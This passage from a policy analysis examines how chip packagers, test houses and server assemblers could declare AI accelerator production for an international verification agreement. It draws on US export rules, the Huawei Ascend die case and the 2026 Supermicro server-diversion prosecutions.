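The attestation must state that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. The company calculates the total by multiplying each advanced die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit on a square millimetre, then adding the results.

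Transistor counts add up across the dies in a package, which explains why BIS involved packagers. If a process fits 100 million transistors on a square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre die has 20 billion, and the fab sees a chip under the limit. Two of these dies in one package have 40 billion, which is over the limit, and only the packager sees them together. The packager also sees the memory, which the fab may not. BIS gave nearly the same example, in which a customer orders a die just below the threshold and pays an OSAT to build it into a product that exceeds the threshold.

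BIS first listed 24 approved companies, all headquartered outside China and Macau. They include large OSATs such as Amkor and ASE, chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the substrate maker Shinko, and testing firms such as Ardentec. KYEC was not among them, and it was still absent from a June 2025 copy of the list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740*. BIS gave no reason. The omission may not matter much for this rule, because only the company that packages a chip can use the attestation route. But treaty drafters who started from the American list would leave out the tester whose count is most independent.

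A company that applies to join the list has to describe its ownership and any ties to governments or armed forces, keep records and allow American officials to inspect its sites. Companies with a parent in China can't apply, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give fabs false information. An agreement that included China could not exclude these companies.

### Why BIS made the fabs report

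BIS requires regular reports from the fabs but not from the approved OSATs. Every quarter, the fabs report on the controlled chips they make for authorized designers. Each report names the designer, includes a completed customer-vetting form, and gives the product names and quantities sold. BIS reasoned that only a few fabs can make such chips, while they work with far more designers and OSATs. Putting the duty on the fabs keeps the burden small and places it on the companies best able to check the others.

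This is a good argument against adding declarants, and it comes from the agency with the most experience of tracking these chips. But it applies less strongly to an international agreement. BIS trusted foreign fabs to tell it who was ordering chips from them, and an inspectorate that suspects a fab's own government can't rely on the fab to check everyone else.

The reports also leave out most of the world's accelerators, because fabs don't have to report on chips made for approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD and Alphabet. BIS therefore receives quantities mainly for the customers it knows least. That suits its purpose, but an inventory would mainly need quantities for the approved designers. The American rule is a precedent for making a packager vouch for what a chip is, but it doesn't require packagers or testers to count chips.

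The rule still appears to be in force in late 2026. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) kept the presumption and moved one deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer will count as authorized only if it has applied for full approval, and only for 180 days after applying. CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulations still included the list of approved OSATs on 16 July (*Supplement No. 7 to Part 740*) and the requirements for companies applying to join it on 6 August (*Supplement No. 4 to Part 748*).

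The rule's reach is less clear because it relies on a worldwide licence requirement in a companion rule, the AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce. Older controls still apply to shipments to China, so the presumption matters most when a chip might end up there.

### The dies that reached Huawei

BIS wrote in the January 2025 rule that Chinese buyers had repeatedly used "intermediaries and/or shell companies" to evade its controls. It named no company, but a large case had come to light in October 2024, when the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator sold by the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die made by TSMC. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing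 any business with Huawei. The United States added Sophgo to a trade blacklist in January 2025.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number of dies at nearly three million, while American officials told the think tank CSIS that it was more than two million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two such dies, so even the lower figure would be enough for a million accelerators.

TSMC already had some of the evidence, because it knew the process and the die size, which are all the BIS transistor formula needs. But the guidance in force at the time warned fabs about chips that had both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, and a fab that delivers bare dies doesn't see the memory. Whoever packaged the Ascend did see it, and a truthful declaration from that packager would have described a large logic die surrounded by HBM, which is an AI accelerator by almost any definition. It would also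 have named Huawei as the customer, or at least given the address where the finished chips went.

The packager was probably in China, however, and might not have been truthful. Even so, TSMC would have declared two million dies sent to Sophgo, and the verifying body would have looked for them in finished packages. If nobody had declared them there, the gap would have averaged 250,000 dies a quarter over eight quarters, about four times the alarm limit of the invented packaging plant.

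A Chinese packager could have closed the gap by falsely declaring two million chips of a harmless kind. That claim would be hard to maintain, because inspectors could ask to see a few chips from a list of test identifiers, open them, and compare the dies with TSMC's wafer maps.

A declaration from a test house in Taiwan would have added less. If an independent company had probed the wafers, its log would have confirmed how many good dies left for Sophgo, but TSMC's own figures would have shown that. Final test, where a tester would have seen a complete accelerator, took place after the dies had left. Drafters should require a declaration from whoever packages or tests a die, wherever the work happens, and treat a die that never reappears in a test log as a reason to investigate.

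If the dies carried the usual fused identification numbers, a single Ascend chip would have been enough to identify the wafer, the date and the order after the fact. As it was, the case came to light because a private company took one apart.

None of this would work for a die made at a Chinese fab and packaged and tested in China, since the same government could influence every figure.

### Chips that skip the test house

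The main weakness of the test count is that a packaging plant can ship an accelerator without testing it, whereas it can't make one without a substrate. If 95 percent of a plant's packages work, a government that wanted 95,000 secret accelerators could take 100,000 untested ones and find the faulty ones after installation.

It would have to make more repairs as a result. If each GPU had a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all four in a compute tray worked would be 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, so nearly one tray in five would need a GPU replaced. Weak chips that burn-in would have caught would fail during use. A commercial cloud company would find this unacceptable, but a secret military project might well tolerate it.

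Chips could also be tested on a hidden line elsewhere. The test machines come mainly from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States, and the same models test phone processors and switch chips, so buying one would not look suspicious. The line would also need the designer's test program and sockets that fit the package, but neither would be hard to get if the designer is part of the scheme.

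A test count is much more useful for confirming declared production than for finding undeclared production. Inspectors could use it to check how many of a packaging plant's declared chips work, how powerful they are and which identifiers they carry. To find chips that a plant hides from the start, inspectors would have to rely on the parts that went into them.

### Test data that companies want to keep private

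Test results are among the most sensitive figures in the industry. From yields, competitors can work out what a chip costs to make, and customers can judge how hard they can bargain. The spread of speeds within a batch shows how well a manufacturing process is working.

Most test data can stay out of a declaration. Inspectors need the number of packages received, passed in each grade, rejected, in stock and shipped, along with the identifiers and destinations, but not voltages, currents or speeds. Even so, anyone with access to the declaration could work out the yield from the totals. In the invented example, 950,000 passes out of 990,000 tested is a yield of 96 percent. Industry objections of this kind come up again in "What each added declarant costs".

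Hashing the identifiers would solve part of the problem. A hash function always turns the same input into the same meaningless string, so each firm could submit only the strings, and the verifying body could match them without learning the originals. But a plain hash would be too weak. A lot usually has 25 wafers, and at sixty dies per wafer that gives only 1,500 possible positions, so an outsider who knew the format could try them all. The firms would need to mix in a secret key, and someone they all trust would have to look after it.

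In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose neutral verification bodies and privacy-preserving data sharing to deal with the industry's secrecy. Their main concern is chip tampering during design or manufacture, and they suggest reserving the strictest checks for the most critical chips. Test houses could follow the same principle by reporting identifiers for every AI accelerator and only totals for other chips.

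## Board and server assembly: many firms, close to the customer

After a chip passes final test, assemblers solder it to a circuit board, build the board into a server and send the server to a customer. They are the last manufacturers to handle an AI chip and often the first to know who will receive it, so their records could link the count of new chips at the factories to the register of chips in data centers. But assemblers far outnumber substrate makers and test houses, and in 2026 prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan accused people who worked for one assembler of helping to send AI servers to China.

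### What each assembler writes down

Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has the same basic layout as the GB200 rack. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes its assembly. At the board stage (L6), a contract manufacturer mounts two Rubin GPUs and one CPU on a board and fixes a single cold plate over all of them. At the tray stage (L10), the boards and other modules plug into one another without internal cables, which were the main source of faults in the previous generation. Nvidia's chief executive says this cut tray assembly time from two hours to five minutes. At the rack stage (L11), an ODM or a server brand installs the finished trays in the rack.

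Assemblers usually record which parts went into which unit, so that they can find the affected servers if a component later proves faulty. The records get closer to the customer at each level:

| Level | What leaves the site | What the assembler's records add | What the assembler may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board (L6) | Board with two GPUs | Which accelerators are on which board | Who will use them |
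| Compute tray (L10) | Tray with four GPUs | Which boards and network cards are in the tray, and whether it works | Often the final user |
| Rack (L11) | Cabinet with 72 GPUs | Which trays are in the rack, who bought it and where it went | What happens after delivery |

Together, these records let an inspector trace an accelerator in a data center back through its board, tray and rack to the original buyer. The records need not depend on printed labels, because assemblers run servers under load before shipping them (NVIDIA describes Wistron using simulation to plan the test areas at its factories), and software can read the identifiers stored in a running server's accelerators.

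Declarations would have to define the unit being counted. Nvidia first announced the Vera Rubin rack as the NVL144, because it was counting processor dies, and only went back to counting packages in December 2025. Two honest firms using different conventions would report figures that differ by a factor of two. Counting racks is even less reliable. Brown (2026), in *Computex 2026*, lists five kinds of rack in the Vera Rubin platform, and the ones for CPUs, storage and network switches contain no GPUs. Another kind holds Groq chips, accelerators of a different design that don't use HBM. Assemblers should therefore declare accelerators by model, with the rack or tray number as a reference.

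### Matching deliveries to the data-center register

Each time a data center's operator updates its entry in the MIRI draft's register, inspectors could compare the change with what assemblers say they delivered to the address:

*unexplained difference = accelerators delivered − increase in the register − accelerators awaiting installation − accelerators returned for repair*

Suppose assemblers declare that they delivered 40 racks, holding 2,880 accelerators, to one site in a quarter, but the operator's entry grows by only 2,160. Of the other 720, 576 are in eight racks still waiting for power, and the operator has sent 72 back. That leaves 72 accelerators unaccounted for.

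*2,880 − 2,160 − 576 − 72 = 72*

The remainder is one rack, which weighs more than a tonne, and an inspector can ask to see it. The result does not depend on an estimate of scrap. An assembler's list alone would have the same gap as American export data, but the register shows what the site holds now.

Comparing a factory's declaration with a data center's works only if different people compile them. Foxconn, the largest contract manufacturer in electronics, builds Nvidia servers and is also building a $1.4 billion AI data center in Taiwan with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 139 racks, according to Nvidia. If Foxconn's factory and data center both declare those racks, the verifying body will have two figures from the same company.

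Repairs are another weak point because they send a steady flow of accelerators out of data centers. If 3 percent of a fleet of five million were returned each year, that would be 150,000 chips a year, and some could disappear on the way. Inspectors could compare two companies' records, since a board that the operator reports as returned should appear on the repairer's list. They have no such second record when a packaging plant scraps a substrate on its own premises. To make the comparison possible, assemblers would have to declare returns and replacements as well as new servers.

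### Few board makers, many rack builders

For Nvidia's systems, the number of firms grows at each step towards the customer. Chu and colleagues name Wistron and Foxconn as the main suppliers of boards for both Blackwell and Rubin. Many companies made Blackwell compute trays because they could buy finished boards from Nvidia and build trays around them for their own clients. For Rubin, only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron have automated tray lines.

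The Rubin tray's design concentrates mass production in three companies, but smaller firms can still buy trays from them or build their own by hand. Chu and colleagues expect hand assembly to be much easier than it was for Blackwell because the modules slot together. The design therefore also makes it easier for a small workshop to build a few hundred trays.

The trade press had expected more concentration than that. In late 2025, Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* reported the bank's claim that Nvidia would supply its partners with finished trays, which account for perhaps 90 percent of a server's cost, and leave them little more than the cabinet to build. The article called the information unofficial and guessed at the same three manufacturers. When an analyst asked Wistron about this on an earnings call, the company said it was still handling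 the work and saw no major impact, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025).

Nvidia's own account neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of three. It names Foxconn, Pegatron, Quanta, Wistron and Inventec as Nvidia's manufacturing and systems partners in Taiwan, but doesn't state who makes boards, trays or racks. It also gives two larger numbers, neither of which counts assemblers. The more than 500 "ecosystem partners" in Taiwan include TSMC, the substrate maker Kinsus and the tester KYEC. The 25 factory sites supply more than a million rack components, and a site that makes components may never handle a GPU. The 25 also exclude plants abroad, although Foxconn and Wistron build Nvidia systems in the United States too.

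At rack level, Brown names 29 companies that build Vera Rubin systems. About ten of them, including NetApp and MinIO, mainly sell storage or software, which leaves about nineteen server companies, including brands such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro as well as the manufacturers themselves. Some of the nineteen will buy their trays from other firms, and some will have another firm on the list build the whole rack, so the number of companies that physically install GPUs in cabinets is uncertain.

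| Level | Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Board (L6) | Mainly Wistron and Foxconn | Mainly Wistron and Foxconn |
| Compute tray (L10) | Many firms | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron on automated lines, others by hand |
| Rack (L11) | Many firms | Up to about nineteen server companies |

Nvidia sells GPUs in full racks and also in groups of eight on a single board, a format called HGX, which server makers build into ordinary chassis. Chu and colleagues report that most Blackwell GPUs go into racks, but Rubin will come in the eight-GPU format too. An eight-GPU server fits in a crate and runs in many existing data centers, while a full rack draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Anyone diverting accelerators would therefore prefer the servers, and a declaration duty that covered only the three companies with automated Rubin lines would miss most of the firms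 that build them.

Google, Amazon and AMD use other assemblers. Analysts most often name the Canadian contract manufacturer Celestica as the builder of Google's TPU boards and trays. For Amazon's Trainium, they name Accton for boards and Wiwynn, an affiliate of Wistron, for servers. Google and Amazon do not publish how they divide the work, so these names are only a starting point for an annex. AMD bought the server builder ZT Systems in 2025, kept its designers and sold its factories to Sanmina, an American contract manufacturer. Chu and colleagues explain that for Helios, AMD's new rack, AMD sells the GPUs and boards, while the rack assemblers buy part of the memory and finish the system. The assemblers therefore have a larger role than in Nvidia's racks.

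An assembler's count is especially useful for Google and Amazon, which install most of their accelerators in their own data centers. Each designs the chip, orders the server and runs the building, so the assembler's delivery figure may be the last one from an outsider before the chip enters the register. Huawei often has no outside assembler to report a count, because it sells much of its Ascend output inside servers it builds itself.

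Boards are the only level with few enough firms, probably fewer than ten groups outside China, for routine declarations to be simple across all these designs. Tray makers would be a reasonable addition for Rubin, since two of the three automated tray makers, Foxconn and Wistron, would already be declaring boards. The drawback of this overlap is that inspectors get no independent count when Foxconn builds its own board into its own tray, whereas they do when Quanta builds a Wistron board into its tray. Rack builders are too numerous for routine declarations, and the line between building a rack and reselling one is too vague.

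Board makers know the least about customers. Wistron can report that a board went to Quanta, but not which cloud company will use it. Nvidia can fill part of the gap because it sells the boards to the firms that build them into servers, so its sales records cover a large part of the market. But those records also name only the next buyer. Only the many server assemblers at the end of the chain know the delivery address, and two criminal cases from 2026 show how useful that address is.

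### The American case against Supermicro insiders

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker, builds many of the eight-GPU servers that use Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with the company: a co-founder who was also a senior vice president and board member, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge the company, as Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) pointed out. Only the broker has admitted in court to the allegations that follow.

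In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the co-founder and the manager directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which it calls Company-1, to order servers as though for the company's own use. Between 2024 and 2025, Company-1 bought about 2.5 billion dollars' worth. Many of the servers were American-made. They passed through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, which allegedly sent them on to customers in China without the necessary licence. Prosecutors say at least 510 million dollars' worth of American-assembled servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

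The prosecutors give no number of chips, but we can estimate it roughly. An eight-GPU server might have cost 400,000 dollars, which is in line with the 30,000 to 40,000 dollars that Palliser gives for a Blackwell GPU. At that price, 2.5 billion dollars would buy 6,250 servers with 50,000 accelerators, and the 510 million dollars would buy about 1,275 servers, or 10,200 accelerators, in a few weeks. These figures could easily be off by a third, since the servers contained a mixture of H100, H200 and B200 chips. Prosecutors do not claim to have traced all 2.5 billion dollars' worth to China.

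Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. The two insiders allegedly got the holds lifted, arranged for a friendly auditor and supplied false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space. Auditors who visited its warehouses allegedly saw non-working replicas, thousands in all, of servers that had already left for China. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators used replicas again for an inspection by the US Commerce Department in December 2025.

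The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He will be sentenced in September 2027 (聯合新聞網, *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*), and the Taiwan manager has yet to appear. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, and Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) covered his plea on 1 April. His trial has moved to March 2027 because his lawyer expects a grand jury subpoena served on the company to produce documents that matter to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

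Supermicro presents itself as a victim. A letter from its chief executive blamed "elaborate schemes" that had deceived federal authorities and the company's own compliance team (Supermicro, 2026). In August the company announced that an investigation led by independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, though the company had dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) noted that an internal investigation in 2024 had reviewed eleven export transactions and found no diversion. The dates in the court records suggest that the alleged scheme was already running by then.

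Eleven transactions are a small sample. If one export order in twenty had been part of the scheme, a random sample of eleven would have missed them all 57 percent of the time. Even a reviewer who drew one of those orders would have found a file prepared to look genuine.

### The Taiwanese case

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung brought charges involving 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia B300 GPUs, an upgraded version of the B200. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reported nine defendants, but Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) and later reports from the court counted eight. One defendant is an Nvidia manager, and two worked for Supermicro's Taiwan business.

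Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 went directly. The other 56 never left Taiwan. At eight GPUs each, the 74 servers would hold 592 GPUs. That is far smaller than the American case, but each server alone would exceed the MIRI draft's threshold for registration.

The buyer was a Taiwanese company that claimed to be the end user. Supermicro would sell B300 systems only to approved customers that signed a statement promising not to resell to restricted buyers. Large orders, which the Associated Press put at more than eight servers, also required a site visit. The sale passed all of these checks. According to UDN, the machine room that the buyer had supposedly rented from a data-center operator lacked the power, racks and network capacity for 130 servers, and the buyer's proof of a lease was only a price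 quotation.

Prosecutors allege that the Nvidia manager knew about the quotation and the unsuitable room, kept this from Nvidia's checkers, and pressed for approval before the review had finished. At the first hearing, in October, he said that prosecutors had misunderstood his job and that many of the decisions were not his alone, according to UDN. A project manager at the data-center operator also denies wrongdoing. He told the court in November that his company was like a landlord and that customers in the industry often move their servers, UDN reported. The court had not reached a verdict at that point.

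Coast guard officers came across the servers while investigating drug smuggling, after the seller's checks and the site visit had failed to uncover the scheme. When the last 56 servers were due to leave for Japan, customs asked for an export permit for strategic goods, and the false information in the application exposed the group. The charges are breach of trust and forgery.

### What an assembler's declaration would have shown

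If an agreement had required Supermicro to declare its production, its figures in both cases would probably have shown that the accelerators it received matched those in the servers it shipped. Company-1 and the Taiwanese buyer did place the orders, and the first deliveries went to the destinations in the paperwork. The alleged lies were about what happened to the servers afterwards, which an assembler doesn't see.

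Adding the buyer's declaration would not have helped much. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro insiders told Company-1 what to order. If so, the two companies' figures would have matched because the same people influenced both. Inspectors would have to consider small groups of colluding employees at otherwise independent firms, as well as common owners, dominant customers and governments. Such groups are harder to spot from a company register.

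A declaration would still have been useful in the American case because the volume was so large. On the rough estimate above, Company-1's purchases would need a site drawing at least 50 megawatts, using Koopmanschap and Barten's equivalence of 10 megawatts to 10,000 H100s. Very few buyers have such a site, and those that do would already have a large entry in the register. Supermicro's compliance team saw the growth in orders and put a hold on them, but their superiors or peers in the company could allegedly get the hold lifted. A verifying body that received delivery totals from every assembler could ask Company-1 where it had installed the servers, and Supermicro's sales staff could not block the question.

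This kind of check would have been much weaker against the Taiwanese scheme. An order of 130 servers is ordinary, so the verifying body would have had no reason to question its size. It would have needed to know that the machine room couldn't hold that many.

Assemblers' records would also have helped after the fact. If inspectors had read the identifiers of the accelerators in a Chinese data center and found chips that the register placed in a Southeast Asian warehouse, Supermicro's lists would have led them to the individual order and the people who approved it. This assumes that the data center was declared and that inspectors could enter it.

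### What checks at the installation site would have added

Both schemes depended on a site that was supposed to hold the servers but did not. The easiest check on such a site is whether it has enough power to run them. An eight-GPU Blackwell server draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load, so 130 of them need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. A data-center operator knows how much power it has sold to a tenant, and the electricity company knows how much the building can draw. If the agreement had required the operator to confirm the available power to the verifying body before the assembler shipped, the quotation would not have been enough. Because one of the accused worked for the operator, however, the confirmation should come from its facilities records and be checked against the grid connection.

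The "landlord" defence points to another gap in the MIRI draft, which would require notice only from whoever moves AI chips. An operator that rents out space should also have to report when a tenant's servers leave, because it may be the only witness with no stake in the sale.

Visits work only if inspectors do more than look. On-site inspection is costly, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve it for high-risk exports. In the American case, visitors allegedly came twice and saw rooms full of replicas. But a replica can't start up, and inspectors would not have had to try many. Suppose that Company-1 claimed to hold 6,250 servers, of which 1,275 were fakes. By the IAEA's sampling formula:

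*n = 6,250 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,275)) ≈ 11.3*

If inspectors switched on twelve servers chosen at random, they would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fake. They would have to pick the servers themselves and read the identifiers from the running chips to make sure a few genuine machines had not been placed where inspectors were likely to choose them.

Avellar and Grunewald also consider video inspection, which is cheaper and easier to stage, but they worry about synthetic footage. Given the replicas, a video walkthrough alone seems unlikely to settle doubts about several thousand servers. It might be enough for a small site if the inspector directs the camera, chooses the server and watches it respond to a random challenge.

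Their third method needs no visit. A trusted "landmark" server sends a question to an accelerator, which signs its answer with the key inside the chip, and the landmark times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

*greatest distance = reply time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2*

A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres from the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a landmark in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds. Delaying a reply can make a chip seem farther away, but not nearer. The method would easily distinguish chips in Southeast Asia from chips in China. Taiwan is harder because Taipei is only about 250 kilometres from the Chinese city of Fuzhou. That distance adds only 2.5 milliseconds to the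 reply time, and ordinary network delays can be larger. The method would need a landmark in Taipei with a fast connection to the data center.

The main limit is that a server in a warehouse is switched off and can't reply, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. In the American case, the cover story was that Company-1 was storing its servers. An agreement could give buyers a deadline, such as 60 days from delivery, for every accelerator to answer from its declared address. A buyer with an honest reason for delay could ask for more time, and an inspector would visit. Long storage would be suspicious in any case, since AI servers lose value quickly and few companies would buy thousands of them to leave in boxes.

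Such a deadline makes the assembler's declaration much more useful, because the declaration lists the accelerators that should reply and gives the date from which the deadline is counted. Without the list, inspectors could time the replies of the chips that a site's operator chose to connect, but would not know which chips were missing.

### When the accused work for the assembler

The alleged conspirators in Taiwan came from the chip designer, the server maker, a distributor, the buyer and the data-center operator. A chain-of-custody check would probably have failed, because dishonest employees at each company could have written matching records. Customs, which had no part in the sale, made the check that worked.

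An assembler's production data come from machines and test stations, and a sales manager would have trouble changing them without help from the factory. Its knowledge of customers comes from sales staff, who have a motive to believe buyers or, as prosecutors allege, to help them. An agreement should therefore take accelerator identifiers, server numbers and delivery addresses directly from the factory and shipping systems. It should give little weight to the assembler's opinion that a customer is genuine, and the verifying body should make its own enquiries about large or unfamiliar buyers.

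Audits need the same separation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest three possible inspectors for exported chips: BIS, the exporting company, and independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. The American case is a strong argument against relying on the exporter, because insiders allegedly arranged for a friendly auditor. Supermicro says it has since tightened its export compliance and that its board has accepted all the recommendations from the independent directors' investigation. Under an agreement, the verifying body should choose the auditor and the date, and compliance staff who put a shipment on hold should be able to report it directly to that body. In the American case, holds by compliance staff were the earliest warning, months before any government inspector arrived.

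The cases are an imperfect guide to an agreement between states, because the accused had to hide from the governments of the United States and Taiwan, which both wanted to stop the shipments. If a government arranged a diversion itself, its customs officers and coast guard would let the servers through. A foreign assembler's list of its deliveries would then be one of the few records that the government couldn't alter.

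## What each added declarant costs

Firms spend time preparing each report that an agreement collects, and the verifying body spends time checking it. Customer data may also leak to rivals. When the reports of two honest firms disagree, somebody has to find out why. Resolving these disagreements takes much more work than filling in forms, because their number depends on how many pairs of declarations inspectors compare, and a single new firm can add a dozen pairs or more.

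### Forty new companies, or three hundred

The table lists the outer-edge companies outside China, whose own suppliers are harder to count from published sources. The column of new declarants counts each company once and leaves out those, such as TSMC, Samsung, ASE and Amkor, that would report anyway because they run core plants.

| Layer | Companies | New declarants | Known sites |
|---|---|---|---|
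| Insulating film | Ajinomoto, Sekisui Chemical | 2 | 2 Ajinomoto plants, plus its contractors |
| Glass cloth | Nittobo, Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya Plastics | 3 | Nittobo's Fukushima site |
| Interposers | UMC, TSMC, Samsung, later SPIL and perhaps Amkor | 1 | Unclear |
| Package substrates | 7 or 8 makers | 7 or 8 | 7 plants of the four main AI suppliers, one of them not yet in production |
| Final test | KYEC, ASE, Amkor, TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 1 | KYEC in Taiwan and Singapore, with an American plant due in 2027 |
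| Circuit boards | Fewer than 10 groups | Up to 9 | Unclear |
| Compute trays | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, plus firms that build by hand | 1 | Unclear |
| Racks | Up to about 19 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin | About 15 | Unclear |

That adds about 40 companies, about 25 of which assemble boards, trays or racks. The rack figure is the least reliable because it covers only Nvidia's systems, and some of those companies may buy their racks already assembled.

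Companies usually have more than one plant. SEMI's *Worldwide Assembly & Test Facility Database* (2026), compiled with the consultancy TechSearch, covers more than 820 sites belonging to more than 300 companies, an average of about 2.7 each. At that ratio, adding 40 companies would bring in roughly 110 sites.

The American foundry rule defines an OSAT as a company responsible for "assembling, packaging, and testing ICs and other semiconductor devices". If a treaty carelessly copied that wording and applied it to chipmakers' own plants as well, it would cover practically all 820 sites in the same database. More than 360 of them can handle compound semiconductors such as silicon carbide and gallium nitride, which go into power electronics and radio chips, not AI processors. At least 150 are contract plants in China, and chipmakers run about 45 more there.

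Filtering sites by end market would help, but not enough. More than 170 sites name AI and high-performance computing among the markets they serve (SEMI, 2026). A plant can list AI alongside cars and phones, so the figure doesn't show how many of these sites ever handle an accelerator.

The total is also growing. The 2024 edition covered 670 sites, according to SEMI's *New edition of database tracks 33% more facilities and highlights advanced packaging* (2024), and the 2025 edition covered 750. Part of the growth comes from better coverage, and the largest recent additions were in China and Taiwan. If the specialists who sell this list are still finding plants, an inspectorate with a broad definition could spend its first years working out who has to declare.

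### Filling in the forms

Two treaties already make many ordinary American firms report. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has 193 member states, requires plants to declare certain chemicals they make or trade, including some with everyday uses. The Additional Protocol, which a state can sign with the IAEA, extends nuclear reporting to companies that never handle uranium, such as makers of reactor parts. BIS collects companies' reports under both.

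The chemical reports took 779 respondents an estimated 14,813 hours a year, or 19 hours each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2019). A later summary, PolicyRisk's *Commerce Tracks 725 Firms' Chemicals for Weapons Treaty Compliance*, gives 15,815 hours for 725 firms, or nearly 22 hours each. The Bureau estimates that the nuclear reports take 549 respondents only 920 hours a year, which is less than two hours per respondent.

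If each of the 40 new chip declarants spent 22 hours on every quarterly report, they would spend about 3,500 hours a year in total, the work of two full-time employees spread over companies that earn billions.

These are a government's estimates of its own paperwork, and listing a million serial numbers is a different job from filling in a form about tonnes of solvent. Chip firms also may not be able to simply send in the records they already keep. When American officials prepared for the CWC, they looked for existing records they could use instead and found none that were suitable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* explains that environmental reports covered manufacturers but not the firms that process or consume chemicals, left out some relevant chemicals, and had later deadlines. Companies'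 internal management data didn't fit either.

BIS has since reduced the burden with online filing and a form on which a plant certifies that nothing has changed from the previous year. Online filing would suit chip firms too, but the no-changes form would not help a substrate maker much because its output changes every quarter.

A single inspection can cost a plant more than a year of reporting. American plants must tell BIS within 90 days what a CWC inspection cost them, and BIS suggests listing the costs of staff time, records and any halt in production separately. The invented packaging plant, with 1,000,000 accelerators a quarter, makes about 11,000 a day. At Palliser's lower price of 30,000 dollars, a one-day halt would delay 330 million dollars' worth of chips, so inspectors would have to work while the line runs.

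### What chip companies complained about

The chip industry's published objections to American rules mostly concern timing and definitions. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the American industry's revenue, commented in March 2025 on the foundry due diligence rule described in "Final test: where each chip is counted and identified". BIS wrote the rule to keep customers from disguising orders for AI chips.

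One complaint was that a fab sometimes needs the packager's statement about the finished package before it can ship the wafer. The package doesn't exist at that point, so the packager can only vouch for a plan. Production declarations would mostly avoid this problem, because firms would report what they had already made.

The association also asked BIS to exempt small batches. Fabs often put several customers' trial designs on one wafer, so that each customer gets a few hundred dies cheaply. The association wanted BIS to exempt these wafers altogether or, failing that, to exempt up to 600 bare dies or ten wafers per user in each run. It made similar requests for fabs' own test chips and for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors.

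A treaty would need some floor of this kind, because declaring prototypes creates paperwork and they add almost no computing power. But the proposed numbers are too high for that purpose. Ten wafers hold about 600 B200 dies, enough for 300 accelerators, while the MIRI draft's register starts at the equivalent of 16 H100s. A customer could also place repeated orders that each fall below the floor. The floor would have to depend on computing power as well as on the number of pieces.

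The association also argued that BIS should not consider test-only firms for its approved list, because only the company that packages a chip can check its transistor count. That is a fair point about transistors, but a test house would not need to know the count to declare how many packages it received and how many worked.

The association's broadest worry was that American controls drive customers to foreign suppliers. This would matter less under an international agreement, because competitors in every member state would have the same duty. It would still matter if a country with a packaging industry stayed outside the agreement.

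None of the seven comments on the foundry provisions objects to the quarterly reports fabs must file. This is weak evidence, since few fabs file them, but it fits the estimates of how many hours the reports take. Companies seem to mind counting their output less than they mind rules that delay shipments or leave it unclear which chips are covered.

### Too many plants to visit

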